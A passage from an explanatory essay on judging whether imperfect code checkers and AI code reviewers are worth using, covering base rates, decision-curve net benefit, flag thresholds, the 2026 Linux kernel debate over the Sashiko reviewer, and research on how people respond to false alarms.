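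Any of these failures can use up the running example's 3,325, though some have to go a long way first. Taking each one alone:

| What goes wrong | The value reaches zero when |
|---|---|
| Flags take longer to deal with | each costs about 30 instead of 5 |
| Several people read every flag | about six people do |
| Readers dismiss true flags | they dismiss 33 of the 40 |
| Readers act on false flags | 35% of false flags cause a change that costs 100 |
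| A gate holds up sound items | each of the 95 delays costs 35 |
| Reviewers relax | they let through 33 defects that they would otherwise have caught |

Wasted reading time is probably the least dangerous of these, because the people affected notice it and tend to complain or switch the checker off. Harmful changes and relaxed reviewers are harder to notice. A developer who has "fixed" correct code believes the flag was right, and nobody records the bugs that a reviewer misses after becoming less careful. If a checker stays in use for a long time despite being worse than nothing, the harm is more likely to come from one of these two problems.

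### When assuming the base rate works better

Psychologists studied a version of this problem in the 1950s with diagnostic tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, compared such tests with giving every patient the more common diagnosis. They held that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than this rule, which uses the base rate alone. They also complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers couldn't tell whether most tests met this standard.

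Meehl's *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956) describes a test that detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly identifies 15% of the others as psychotic, in a setting where 10% of patients are psychotic. Per 100 patients, the test misses 1.5 of the 10 who are psychotic and wrongly labels 13.5 of the other 90, which makes 15 errors. The test is valid, in that a positive result makes psychosis more likely, but a clinic that follows it makes more errors than one that calls everyone non-psychotic, which makes only 10.

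The general condition is easy to derive. Without the test, the errors are all the missed cases, a share *b* of the population. With it, they are the remaining misses, *b* (1 − *s*), plus the false positives, (1 − *b*) *f*. The test reduces errors only if

*b s* > (1 − *b*) *f*

True positives have to outnumber false positives, so precision has to be above 50%. The break-even formula also gives 50% if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss and reading takes no effort (*V* = *d* = 1 and *r* = 0).

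The running example's checker has a precision of 30%, so it fails this condition, which is why it was less accurate than a script that passes everything. This doesn't contradict the 3,325 figure, because Meehl and Rosen's condition applies when someone accepts every positive result and both kinds of error are equally bad. Those assumptions fit a gate on low-stakes items fairly well, but not an advisory checker, where a person reads each flag and usually loses only a few minutes on a false one. Meehl acknowledges this limitation and notes that anyone who can say how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other can put that ratio into the inequalities.

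A change that increases a checker's total errors can still be worth making if the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds. Meehl imagines a better version of a test for schizophrenia that detects 20% more of the schizophrenic patients and wrongly identifies 5% more of the others. In a clinic where one patient in ten is schizophrenic, it adds 4.5 errors for every two it removes. The same change to the running example's checker would catch all 50 defects, ten more than before, and raise 47.5 more false flags. The total number of errors would rise by 37.5, but the checker's value would increase by about 712.

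A test that catches every case can still be right less often than assuming that no one is a case. In *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, Vrieze (2016) tabulates results for one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. At one cut-off, the scale caught every case and correctly cleared 68% of the other people. Where 45% of people were cases, it classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that no one was a case. Where 16% were cases, it classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for the same assumption.

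Much of machine learning still uses the measure that Meehl found inadequate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to check how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated classifiers that sort items into two groups. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and more than half the papers used it. Flores and colleagues show that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. Few people who run a checker consider a missed security hole as bad as five wasted minutes, so they can't use an accuracy score to decide whether the checker is worth using.

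### Net benefit

Medical statisticians have since found a convenient way to account for the harm from each kind of error. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A doctor first decides how likely a disease must be before the next step, such as a biopsy, is worth taking. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

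Those odds set the exchange rate between true and false positives. If *w* is the odds at the threshold,

net benefit = *s b* − *f* (1 − *b*) *w*

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea, though not the name, to Peirce, who scored a method of prediction by the profit from its true positives minus the loss from its false positives.

For an advisory checker, the "next step" is reading the item, and the threshold is the break-even precision. That is 5% in the running example, so *w* is 1/19. The net benefit is 0.04 − 0.095/19, or 0.035, which makes the checker as good as one that raises 35 true flags per 1,000 items and no false ones. Each true flag is worth 95 after subtracting the cost of reading it, so the total is 3,325, as before.

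A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because people disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. It also includes lines for two strategies that need no test, treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and colleagues say a test must beat both before anyone uses it. In their example, a test has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of the men have high-grade cancer. With those figures, the test beats doing no biopsies at thresholds below 31% and beats biopsying everyone at thresholds above 7%.

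The upper limit is the test's precision, and the lower limit is the share of men with a negative result who have cancer. If the threshold is above the upper limit, even a positive result doesn't justify a biopsy, and if it is below the lower limit, even a negative result doesn't justify skipping one. In both cases, the result shouldn't change the decision. For the checker in the running example, the upper limit is 30% and the lower limit is 1.2%.

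In real data the useful range can be wide. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, applied the method to 740 men who had a prostate biopsy, about a quarter of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to decide whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. Since few men would demand even a 50% risk before agreeing to a biopsy, the model was the best of the three options for nearly any patient. But the 2019 guide mentions another prostate biopsy model that was worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the chance of cancer.

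Net benefit can also include the cost of running the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest estimating the most patients one would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number. A team that would run a perfect checker on at most 200 items per defect found would subtract 0.005, which lowers the running example's net benefit from 0.035 to 0.030.

### The best affordable alternative

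"Better than no check" is thus a low standard if a team has other options. Reading everything is one of them, and whether it beats the checker depends on what a defect is worth:

| Worth of a caught defect | No check | Read the checker's flags | Read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −275 | −4,500 |
| 100 | 0 | 3,325 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 39,325 | 45,000 |

If each missed defect costs 1,000, using the checker is far better than no check but worse than reading everything. Compared with reading everything, a team that relies on the checker saves 4,325 in reading time but misses ten defects worth 10,000, for a net loss of 5,675. The two strategies break even when a defect is worth about 430, so a checker that is good enough for a website's typos may be a poor substitute for full human review of pacemaker software.

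The alternative also has to fit the time available. Reading all 1,000 items takes 5,000 units of time, so a team with only 675 can't do it, even though full review would be worth more. The team could instead read 135 items chosen some other way. Random choice finds about seven defects, so the checker's 40 are a large improvement whatever a defect is worth. Flores and colleagues point out that when reading time is fixed, the decisions are no longer independent, and the best checker is the one with the highest precision among the items that people will actually read.

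Sometimes the alternative is a simpler checker. For example, a script might raise only 40 flags on the running example's items, 30 of them correct. If false flags waste only time, the original checker is the better choice, worth 3,325 compared with 2,800 for the script. If a tenth of the false flags lead to harmful changes, the script is better, worth 2,700 compared with 2,375 for the original checker.

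A team that already runs the script should count only what the noisier checker adds. Suppose it repeats all 40 of the script's flags and raises 95 more, ten of them right. The extra flags add 1,000 and reading them subtracts 475, so the checker is worth 525 to the team if nobody acts on the false ones. Including the harmful changes made in response to false flags subtracts another 850, which leaves the team 325 worse off. With those changes also included, the same checker would be worth 2,375 to a team with no check at all.

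## Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

The checker in the running example raises 135 flags on the 1,000 items, but with a different threshold it could raise 25 or 315. The threshold is how strong the evidence of a defect has to be before the checker flags an item. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses, and a more lenient one does the opposite.

Suppose the checker gives each item a suspicion score, and the scores fall into five bands:

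| Suspicion score | Defective items | Sound items | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| High | 12 | 25 | 32% |
| Medium | 8 | 65 | 11% |
| Low | 5 | 175 | 3% |
| Very low | 5 | 680 | 0.7% |

Whoever runs the checker decides how far down this table to flag. Stopping after the third band gives the 40 true flags and 95 false ones from earlier. The next table shows what each choice is worth if reading a flag subtracts 5 and catching a defect adds 100, as before. The last two columns each change one assumption.

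| Bands flagged | Sensitivity | Precision | Value | Value if a tenth of false flags cause a change that costs 100 | Value if a caught defect is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 40% | 80% | 1,875 | 1,825 | 19,875 |
| Top two | 64% | 52% | 2,890 | 2,590 | 31,690 |
| Top three | 80% | 30% | 3,325 | 2,375 | 39,325 |
| Top four | 90% | 14% | 2,925 | 225 | 43,425 |
| All five | 100% | 5% | 0 | −9,500 | 45,000 |

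Reading three bands is best under the original assumptions, two if false flags lead to harmful changes, and all five if defects do serious damage. In that last case the team may as well read everything without the checker.

### The best threshold

A band is worth flagging if its share of defective items is above the break-even precision. With the original costs, the break-even precision is 5%, so the medium band is worth flagging and the low band isn't.

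Signal detection theory, which studies how to tell a real signal from noise, expresses the same rule with a likelihood ratio, *L*. This is the share of defective items that get a particular score, divided by the share of sound items that get it. A flag with probability *p* of being right is worth *p V* − *r* − (1 − *p*) *d*, which is positive when the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are above (*r* + *d*)/(*V* − *r*). By Bayes' rule, those odds equal *L* × *b*/(1 − *b*). The checker should therefore flag an item when

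*L* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × ((*r* + *d*) / (*V* − *r*))

The first fraction is the odds against a defect before the check. The second is the loss from a false flag divided by the net gain from a true one. In the running example, the right-hand side is 19 × 5/95, which is 1. The medium band contains 16% of the defective items and 6.8% of the sound ones, so its *L* is 2.3 and the checker should flag it. If false flags cause an average of 10 in further damage, the right-hand side rises to 3 and the checker should no longer flag the medium band.

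The threshold should also become stricter as defects become rarer. With the original costs, a checker that flags three bands stops being worth using when the base rate falls to about 0.65%. A team doesn't have to retire the checker at that point, because flagging only the top two bands is still worth about 240 per 1,000 items.

Overall precision is a poor guide for setting the threshold because it averages over easy and hard cases. With three bands flagged, 30% of all flags are right. Only 11% of those in the third band are right, but reading that band still adds 435 to the total. A team that insisted on 80% precision would skip many flags worth reading.

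With a language model, the threshold for flagging a problem is often set by a sentence in the prompt. Trębacz and colleagues tried a range of instructions with OpenAI's code reviewer. Asking it to report only the most critical and certain problems gave higher precision, while asking it to share as many findings as possible gave higher recall. Wording is a cruder control than a cutoff on a numerical score, because nobody knows in advance how many flags a change will add or remove.

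The trade-off between false alarms and misses applies to a given checker, but a better checker can reduce both. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it had only the proposed change. Giving it more computing time mostly reduced false alarms. A team that finds no available threshold acceptable may do better to give the checker more context.

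### The case for fewer false alarms

The warning that pm215 recalled, against having more than 30% of reports wrong, comes from the people who built Coverity. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes a vicious circle that can start above that level. Users who no longer trust the tool label complicated true reports as false, which lowers their trust further. Bessey and colleagues saw this happen even when the reports that started it were correct but hard to understand. They aimed to keep wrong reports below 20% for their established checks, and when they had to choose, they usually preferred reducing false positives to finding more bugs.

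By this standard, the running example's checker should flag only the top band. That lowers the value on paper by 1,450, from 3,325 for three bands to 1,875, but the higher figure assumes that people keep reading. If they would certainly keep reading at the strict setting, the lenient one is better only if the chance that they also keep reading there is above 56% (1,875/3,325). Nobody can calculate that chance from the checker's error rates. Coverity's builders were in effect saying that it was low, based on watching many customers.

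They also warned that the first few reports matter far more than the rest. If the first three or so are wrong, people tend to conclude that the tool is bad. If a team flags three bands and shows the flags in random order, the chance that the first three are all false is about 35%, compared with under 1% if it flags only the top band. But the team can get the same protection while keeping all 135 flags if it shows the most suspicious ones first. *False positives over time*, by Coverity co-founder Andy Chou (2005), explains that Coverity ranked its reports.

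Chou's main point is that false positives accumulate. Developers fix real defects but leave sound code as it is, so a second scan of the running example's items would raise the same 95 false flags and none of the 40 true ones. Coverity dealt with this by recording which reports users had dismissed and carrying those dismissals over to later scans. A checker that examines only new changes largely avoids the problem.

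Coverity's policy meant giving up some kinds of true report. For many years the product didn't look for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, because they were hard to explain to users, though not especially hard to find. Bessey and colleagues also acknowledge that customers rarely mind missed bugs, because they never see them. The exceptions are customers who plant bugs to test the tool, or who ask whether it would have found the one that hurt them last week. A vendor therefore hears much more about false positives than about misses, and could easily set a stricter threshold for reporting bugs than is best for the customer's code. The 20% and 30% figures are good evidence about what keeps people using a tool, but they come from one company's experience, not an experiment.

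OpenAI reached a similar position with its own reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that safeguards often fail, even when they work technically, because they are so impractical that people bypass them. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall to gain developers' trust, and planned to raise recall only as far as reliability allowed. They tried the reviewer in their own team, then across the company, and then released it publicly. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day.

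Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on machine-written code, but acknowledge that the two groups of changes may differ. The gap could mean that more of the comments on Codex's code were wrong, or that people are less inclined to revise code they didn't write.

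These percentages, like Google's effective false positives, depend on how authors responded, so none of them is the reviewer's precision. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour's investigation. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge other people's code. So the 47% of comments that led to no change don't show that the reviewer did worse than Coverity's limit. More than 80% of the reactions people left on comments were positive, although people who ignore a comment may not leave a reaction.

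The best evidence that the policy worked would be fewer bugs in the finished code. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need follow-up fixes, which is consistent with the policy working, but better coding models could have had the same effect. The reviewer covers every change at OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that engineers trust it because the review is automatic. Many engineers also choose to run it before submitting their code, which is stronger evidence.

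A strict threshold can leave many defects undiscovered. In October, Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes on software, looked up the results of GitHub's ReviewBench, a benchmark for AI code review. The top entry, a version of GitHub's Copilot reviewer, had a precision of 87.8% and found 26% of the confirmed issues. At those rates, a reviewer checking code with 50 defects would catch 13, miss 37 and raise about two false flags. Such a reviewer wastes very little time, but a team would be making a serious mistake if it relied on one and stopped looking for bugs.

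### The case for fewer misses

A lenient threshold makes sense when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. The clearest cases are severe or irreversible defects, such as a bug that destroys data or a security hole in equipment that nobody can update. In the running example, raising the value of a caught defect from 100 to 1,000 lowers the required *L* from 1 to about 0.1, so even items in the very low band become worth reading.

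Making flags easier to verify has the same effect. If the effort of reading a flag falls from 5 to 0.5 and a defect is still worth 100, the required *L* is again about 0.1. A checker that supplies a test reproducing each crash can therefore be wrong much more often than one that supplies only an argument and still be worth using, because a developer can run the test and see whether the program fails. This is one reason it is hard to defend a single acceptable share of wrong flags for all tools.

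A checker can also filter its own flags before a person reads them. Sashiko, the Linux kernel reviewer, begins with seven stages that look at a change from different angles, such as memory management, security and hardware. According to the documentation for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, later stages merge duplicates, drop concerns that don't survive a comparison with the code, filter out false positives and estimate severity. The early stages can be lenient because their mistakes only use up computing time. But the final filter still has its own threshold, and any real bug it drops is a miss.

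Training is the clearest case for tolerating false alarms. When OpenAI trains models to write code, automated graders check the results, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for these graders to be over-sensitive. They want the graders to catch as many mistakes as possible, and no developer has to read the false alarms. Suppose that reading takes no time and that wrongly rejecting a sound answer does a hundredth as much harm as accepting a defective one. The required *L* is then 0.19, and the best grader for the running example's items would reject 270 sound answers to catch 45 of the 50 defective ones, a record that would lead most developers to switch off a reviewer.

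But false alarms can also do harm in training, because a model trained against an over-sensitive grader may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, which makes later review harder. Graders may also have information about what a task requires, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended. For these reasons, Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both training and review.

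A team can also start with high coverage and cut back later. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic first established high coverage and deep automated reviews, then began looking for the least human review time that didn't increase reverts (changes the team had to undo) or incidents. This order is sensible because a team that starts with very few flags can't easily find out what it is missing. The team also judges the threshold by its effect on reverts and incidents instead of by a precision target. But a rare, disastrous bug may not show up in either count until it is too late.

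### The Linux kernel and Sashiko

In spring 2026, Linux kernel developers argued about all of these issues. On 17 March, Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced that Sashiko was reviewing every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and that Google was paying for the computing. According to the documentation, Sashiko scored 53.6% on the test of 1,000 later-fixed bugs. A couple of months earlier, it had scored only a little over 30%.

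The test can't show whether Sashiko is better than human reviewers, because it includes only bugs that they missed, so they score zero however good they are. Nobody counted the bugs that people had caught and Sashiko would have missed. The documentation nevertheless cites the reviewers' misses to suggest that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. The result does show that Sashiko finds many bugs that the existing process lets through, which is what a project wants from an additional check.

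Gushchin said much less about false positives. He wrote that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised too many trivial points. The documentation gives a rough estimate of 20% and adds only that most of the false positives are a "gray zone".

Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, was among the first to respond. He found Sashiko noisier than the earlier review prompts it builds on, which the kernel developer Chris Mason wrote. But it had also found bugs in his own patches, which he planned to fix, and he called it very useful as an additional tool. Gushchin replied that Mason's prompts had been heavily weighted towards avoiding false positives, even if that meant missing real issues, and that Mason was thinking of relaxing them. The two tools therefore differed partly in their threshold for reporting a problem, and Stoakes preferred the one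 with the higher threshold.

The real argument began two days later. LWN reported that a discussion of a patch set that tidied up one memory-management function led Andrew Morton to propose compulsory replies. In the thread *mm/huge_memory: refactor zap_huge_pmd()*, Morton (2026) suggested that authors post their patches, read the AI review after 24 hours, perhaps prepare a new version, then wait another 24 hours and repeat if necessary. He soon went further and said he wouldn't accept patches until all the questions in Sashiko's review were "resolved or convincingly refuted". He also intended to hold back any patches that Sashiko had failed to apply to its own copy of the kernel.

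Morton defended this by arguing that the first rule of kernel development is not to add bugs, that Sashiko finds bugs, and that a 50% hit rate justifies the time people spend checking its output. Pedro Falcato, another developer in the discussion, agreed that Sashiko was better than nothing but thought it should stay optional unless it became better than the maintainers.

Stoakes also put the hit rate at about 50%, counting individual comments, so he and Morton disagreed less about the checker's precision than about what follows from it. At 50% precision, a comment is worth handling if *V* is more than 2*r* + *d*, so a caught bug has to be worth more than twice the effort of handling a comment, plus the damage that an average false comment does. A kernel bug can affect an enormous number of machines, so *V* looks large, which favors Morton. Stoakes objected mostly that *r* and *d* were much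 larger than Morton assumed, and that the burden would fall on the wrong people.

Stoakes said that one Sashiko review of his work was full of useless points, including a mistaken claim about how a debugging macro works, and that he didn't want to explain every time why he was ignoring such things. Stoakes later listed the problems he expected from a compulsory rule:

- New contributors might keep rewriting correct patches to satisfy mistaken comments, until a human reviewer told them to stop.
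- Sashiko might contradict a maintainer.
- Patches might miss a release because their author hadn't answered a comment that was wrong anyway.
- Running the tool again often produces new comments, so authors could never be sure they had finished.
- Some comments are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter, and the experts are already overworked.

The rule about failed patches was the easiest to criticise. Stoakes had spent a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches. Two of them applied cleanly to the memory-management code but failed to apply in Sashiko, which authors could do nothing about.

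Gushchin didn't support requiring an answer to every finding, but thought it was reasonable to expect answers on critical and high-severity ones. Gushchin also asked the others to imagine a system that found every bug but had a false positive rate of 20%. In the running example, such a system would be worth more than the existing checker (3,800 compared with 3,325), even if the 20% meant the share of sound items it flagged. Stoakes answered that Sashiko was very far from that, and that the rules had to suit the tool they had. He added that human reviewers improve with experience, whereas Sashiko can keep producing comments indefinitely.

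Reviewers' time was a concern for other reasons too. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up the role because poor AI-written patches were wasting so much time. In November, Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argued that the speed of large open-source projects has always depended on review rather than on how fast people write code. Both sides could accept that, since it supports using an automated reviewer but also limiting how much of the maintainers' time it takes.

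### The compromises

Most of the practical proposals avoided the choice between a strict and a lenient Sashiko by sending different findings to different people. Gushchin had promised from the start not to turn on public emails for any part of the kernel unless its maintainers agreed. Maintainers who opted in could have reviews sent to the patch's author alone, to maintainers, to volunteers or to the whole mailing list. He also suggested sending authors every finding, including typos, and copying in maintainers only on serious concerns.

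Sending reviews to authors first is probably the best of these ideas. An author already has the patch in mind, so a comment takes less time to judge, and any bug fixed at that stage never reaches a maintainer. In LWN's comments, pbonzini similarly wrote that Sashiko was worth reading for developers who write complex changes but not yet ready for maintainers. The main risk is that inexperienced authors will believe every comment.

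Unlike a stricter threshold, a severity filter specifically removes findings that would be worth little even if they were right, so it raises *V* as well as reducing the number of flags. Stoakes wanted maintainers to consider only critical and high-severity findings, and only when judging them didn't take long. Gushchin's position is similar, except that he would expect maintainers to answer those findings, while Stoakes would let each maintainer decide. Stoakes also asked for a way to mark each comment with a tick or a cross, which would spare people from writing replies and give Gushchin the feedback he needed.

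The complaints continued. In June, a reviewer in the memory-management group still disliked Sashiko interrupting a review to mention unrelated problems. In July, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that an argument over Sashiko had led Torvalds, the creator of Linux, to declare that Linux is not an anti-AI project and that AI is clearly a useful tool. That didn't answer Stoakes, because he had called Sashiko useful in his first message. Later that month, Morton linked to a Sashiko report on one of Stoakes's own fixes and asked whether he should be worried about it. Morton had already said that he would add the patches to his testing queue, so in this case, at least, the report didn't block anything.

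Sashiko's measured precision now looks much better than it did in March. In a later count covering 1,500 email threads, about 10% of its findings were false, 85% were true and the rest were marginal. For high-severity findings, the accuracy was almost 97%. If those figures hold for memory management, Sashiko meets Coverity's 20% standard even if the marginal findings count as false, and its high-severity findings exceed the 90% signal that Stoakes suggested waiting for. The figures don't prove that his estimate of 50% was wrong, since he was judging an earlier version on unusually intricate code.

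### What would settle the dispute

The first step is to measure how often individual comments are right in each part of the kernel and at each level of severity. Exelbierd's *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* found that Sashiko hardly ever repeated a finding across reviews, which rules out repetition as an explanation for the maintainers' frustration. But it sorted comments by subject and didn't judge whether they were correct, which takes an expert for each one. The people who handle the comments could provide much of this data by marking each one right or wrong, preferably with a second expert checking a sample.

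The time it takes to handle a comment matters at least as much, but nobody in the dispute gave a figure for it. If each comment takes 15 minutes, finding a valid one takes 30 minutes at 50% precision and about 18 minutes at 85%. If each takes an hour, finding a valid one takes two hours at 50% and 71 minutes at 85%. The improvement in precision since March would therefore save less time than a fourfold reduction in handling time. Authors' and maintainers' time should be recorded separately, because an hour of a maintainer's time is harder to replace.

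It would also help to know how often a wrong comment leads an author to add a bug, which the LWN commenter iabervon worried about. If that is rare, *d* is small and Morton's case becomes much stronger. If it is common among newcomers, it might make sense to have an experienced developer look at the comments before a newcomer acts on them.

The kernel developers could test the compulsory rule by requiring answers to Sashiko's comments on a randomly chosen half of the patches and leaving them optional on the rest. They could then compare the time spent and the number of bugs that turn up later. Comparing groups that opted in with groups that didn't would be easier but less reliable, since the keenest groups probably differ in other ways. The extra time spent would be visible within weeks, but any reduction in bugs might take years to show. The fix that Morton asked Stoakes about in July was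 for a bug that had been in the kernel since 2018.

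## How people and models respond to false alarms

A checker's value depends on how people respond to its verdicts, which changes as they learn how often it is wrong. Researchers who study alarms use a distinction Meyer made in the early 2000s between compliance and reliance. People comply when they act on a flag, and they rely on the checker when they relax because it flagged nothing, for example by reading passed code less carefully.

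Compliance (acting on a flag) and reliance (trusting a pass) can differ for the same checker. In the running example, only 30% of flags are right, but 855 of the 865 passes are, or almost 99%. The sensible response is to check every flag before acting on it and to leave most passed items alone. False alarms should reduce compliance, because they make a flag weaker evidence, and misses should reduce reliance.

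In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. People generally acted on alarms without checking more often when a larger share of the alarms were right, and they trusted silence more often when it was more reliable. When the automation did worse, they looked at the underlying information more often. In Schuler's own experiments, people who knew in advance how likely the automation was to be right adjusted slightly faster than people who had to find out. Printing a checker's measured precision next to its flags would be an easy way to get the same benefit.

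Schuler's participants got feedback after every trial, which developers rarely get. A developer can often tell within minutes that a flag is false, but may not learn about a missed defect for months, if ever. So false alarms quickly reduce compliance, while people can keep relying on a checker that misses half the defects.

### The 70% crossover

According to the best-known estimate, people tend to do worse with an aid than without one when the aid is less than 70% reliable. The estimate comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of 20 studies that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, though they count only 16 studies. For each of 35 data points, Wickens and Dixon recorded whether the aid had made performance significantly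 better, significantly worse or neither, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero, the point of no net benefit or harm, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

"Reliability" here means accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. The advice from Coverity's builders that no more than 30% of reports should be wrong is about a different measure, precision, which is the share of reports that are right. The checker in the running example has an accuracy of 89.5%, well above the crossover, but a precision of 30%.

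Accuracy and precision are closer together in laboratory studies because experimenters usually make the events common. An aid that catches 70% of events and correctly ignores 70% of non-events has a precision of 70% if half of all trials contain an event. If only 5% do, its precision is 11%, although its accuracy is still 70%. The crossover therefore can't serve as a minimum precision for a checker that looks for rare defects.

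Conflict Probe warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Rein and colleagues found that its accuracy depended on how many harmless pairs of aircraft the analysts included. For the same warnings, accuracy was above 72% with a generous number of harmless pairs and below 39% with none.

They also repeated the synthesis with a better method, measuring how much each aid helped or hurt instead of whether the difference was statistically significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated that aids start to help rather than hurt at 65% reliability, with a 95% interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in results. Precision and the share of events caught had no statistically reliable relationship with the benefit. The false positive rate seemed to have a weak relationship with it, but the direction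 of that relationship changed when they removed four outliers.

Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made anything worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, in which people had to deal with alarms while doing something else. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues couldn't have estimated a crossover. The harm may still be real, but two such similar studies are weak evidence for a general threshold. Some other aids that were 67% accurate helped people a great deal in a simple visual search, where they had nothing else to do.

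In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021), people had to tell signals from noise, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid didn't. This fits the idea that aids start to help at an accuracy somewhere between 60% and 85%, although an aid that fails to help is less worrying than one that hurts.

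People also gave the aids too little weight. This did little harm with the 60% aid, since the best strategy was to mostly ignore it, but with the 96% aid they did far worse than they could have. A team that improves its checker may therefore benefit less than the error rates predict, because readers continue to doubt its results.

### False alarms against misses

Two experiments by overlapping groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether false alarms or misses do more harm. In both, people used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a display for problems. An aid sounded or showed an alarm.

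Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alerting aid that made as many misses as false alarms, and another 12 had an aid that made four false alarms for every miss. The second group did better at both tasks. Its average tracking error was 245, compared with 274 for the first group, and its score for telling dangerous aircraft from safe ones was 3.38, compared with 1.89, on a scale where zero means guessing. Since their aid missed little, pilots in the second group could probably look away from the traffic display without much risk.

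In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used some mental arithmetic to monitor a gauge for failures. Some worked alone, some had a perfect aid, and the rest had an aid that was right 60% of the time and made either only false alarms or only misses. Students whose aid raised false alarms scored 2.04 at detecting failures, compared with 3.03 for students with no aid, and took more than twice as long to respond. Students whose aid missed failures scored 2.61, which wasn't significantly worse than having no aid.

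The false alarms also made the students rely less on the aid's silence, even though it never missed a failure. The students knew what type of error to expect and could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded an alarm, yet they tracked the target worse than the unaided group even before any alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the alarms kept interrupting people, or that such obvious mistakes made them distrust the aid altogether. Schuler, by contrast, found that people adjusted to alarms and to silence separately, so it is unclear how generally false alarms reduce reliance on silence.

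The aids themselves explain much of the conflict:

| | Dixon: false alarms only | Dixon: misses only | Colcombe: mostly false alarms | Colcombe: equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events flagged | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 42 of 46 | 36 of 46 |
| Non-events flagged | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 16 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of an event before an alarm | 50% | 50% | 58% | 58% |
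| Chance of an event after an alarm | 56% | 100% | 72% | 78% |

Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, and each alarm raised the chance of a failure by only six percentage points, so it interrupted people constantly and gave them almost no information. The false-alarm-prone aid in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment with pilots was much more informative. They compared it with an aid they call "miss-prone", which actually made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Their experiment therefore favours a somewhat more lenient threshold over a neutral one, but it can't show that either aid was better than none, because no group of pilots worked without one.

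The pilots may also have benefited from distrusting their alarms. In some conditions they responded about a second later, when a collision course was easier to see. But Wickens and Colcombe found the size of the improvement hard to explain, and they warn against assuming it would hold for rare events, where well under half of all alarms may be correct. In the running example, too, well under half of the checker's alarms are correct.

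Dixon's two imperfect aids were equally accurate, but one did much more damage. A single accuracy threshold for when a checker is worth using can't capture that difference. Anyone choosing a checker would do better to consider how much each flag changes the odds of a defect and what the reader has to stop doing to look at it.

### Alarm fatigue

False alarms make people less likely to act on flags, and when this goes far enough, people stop looking at them, which is called alarm fatigue. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being flooded with false positives until "you miss the real issues because you start ignoring the feedback".

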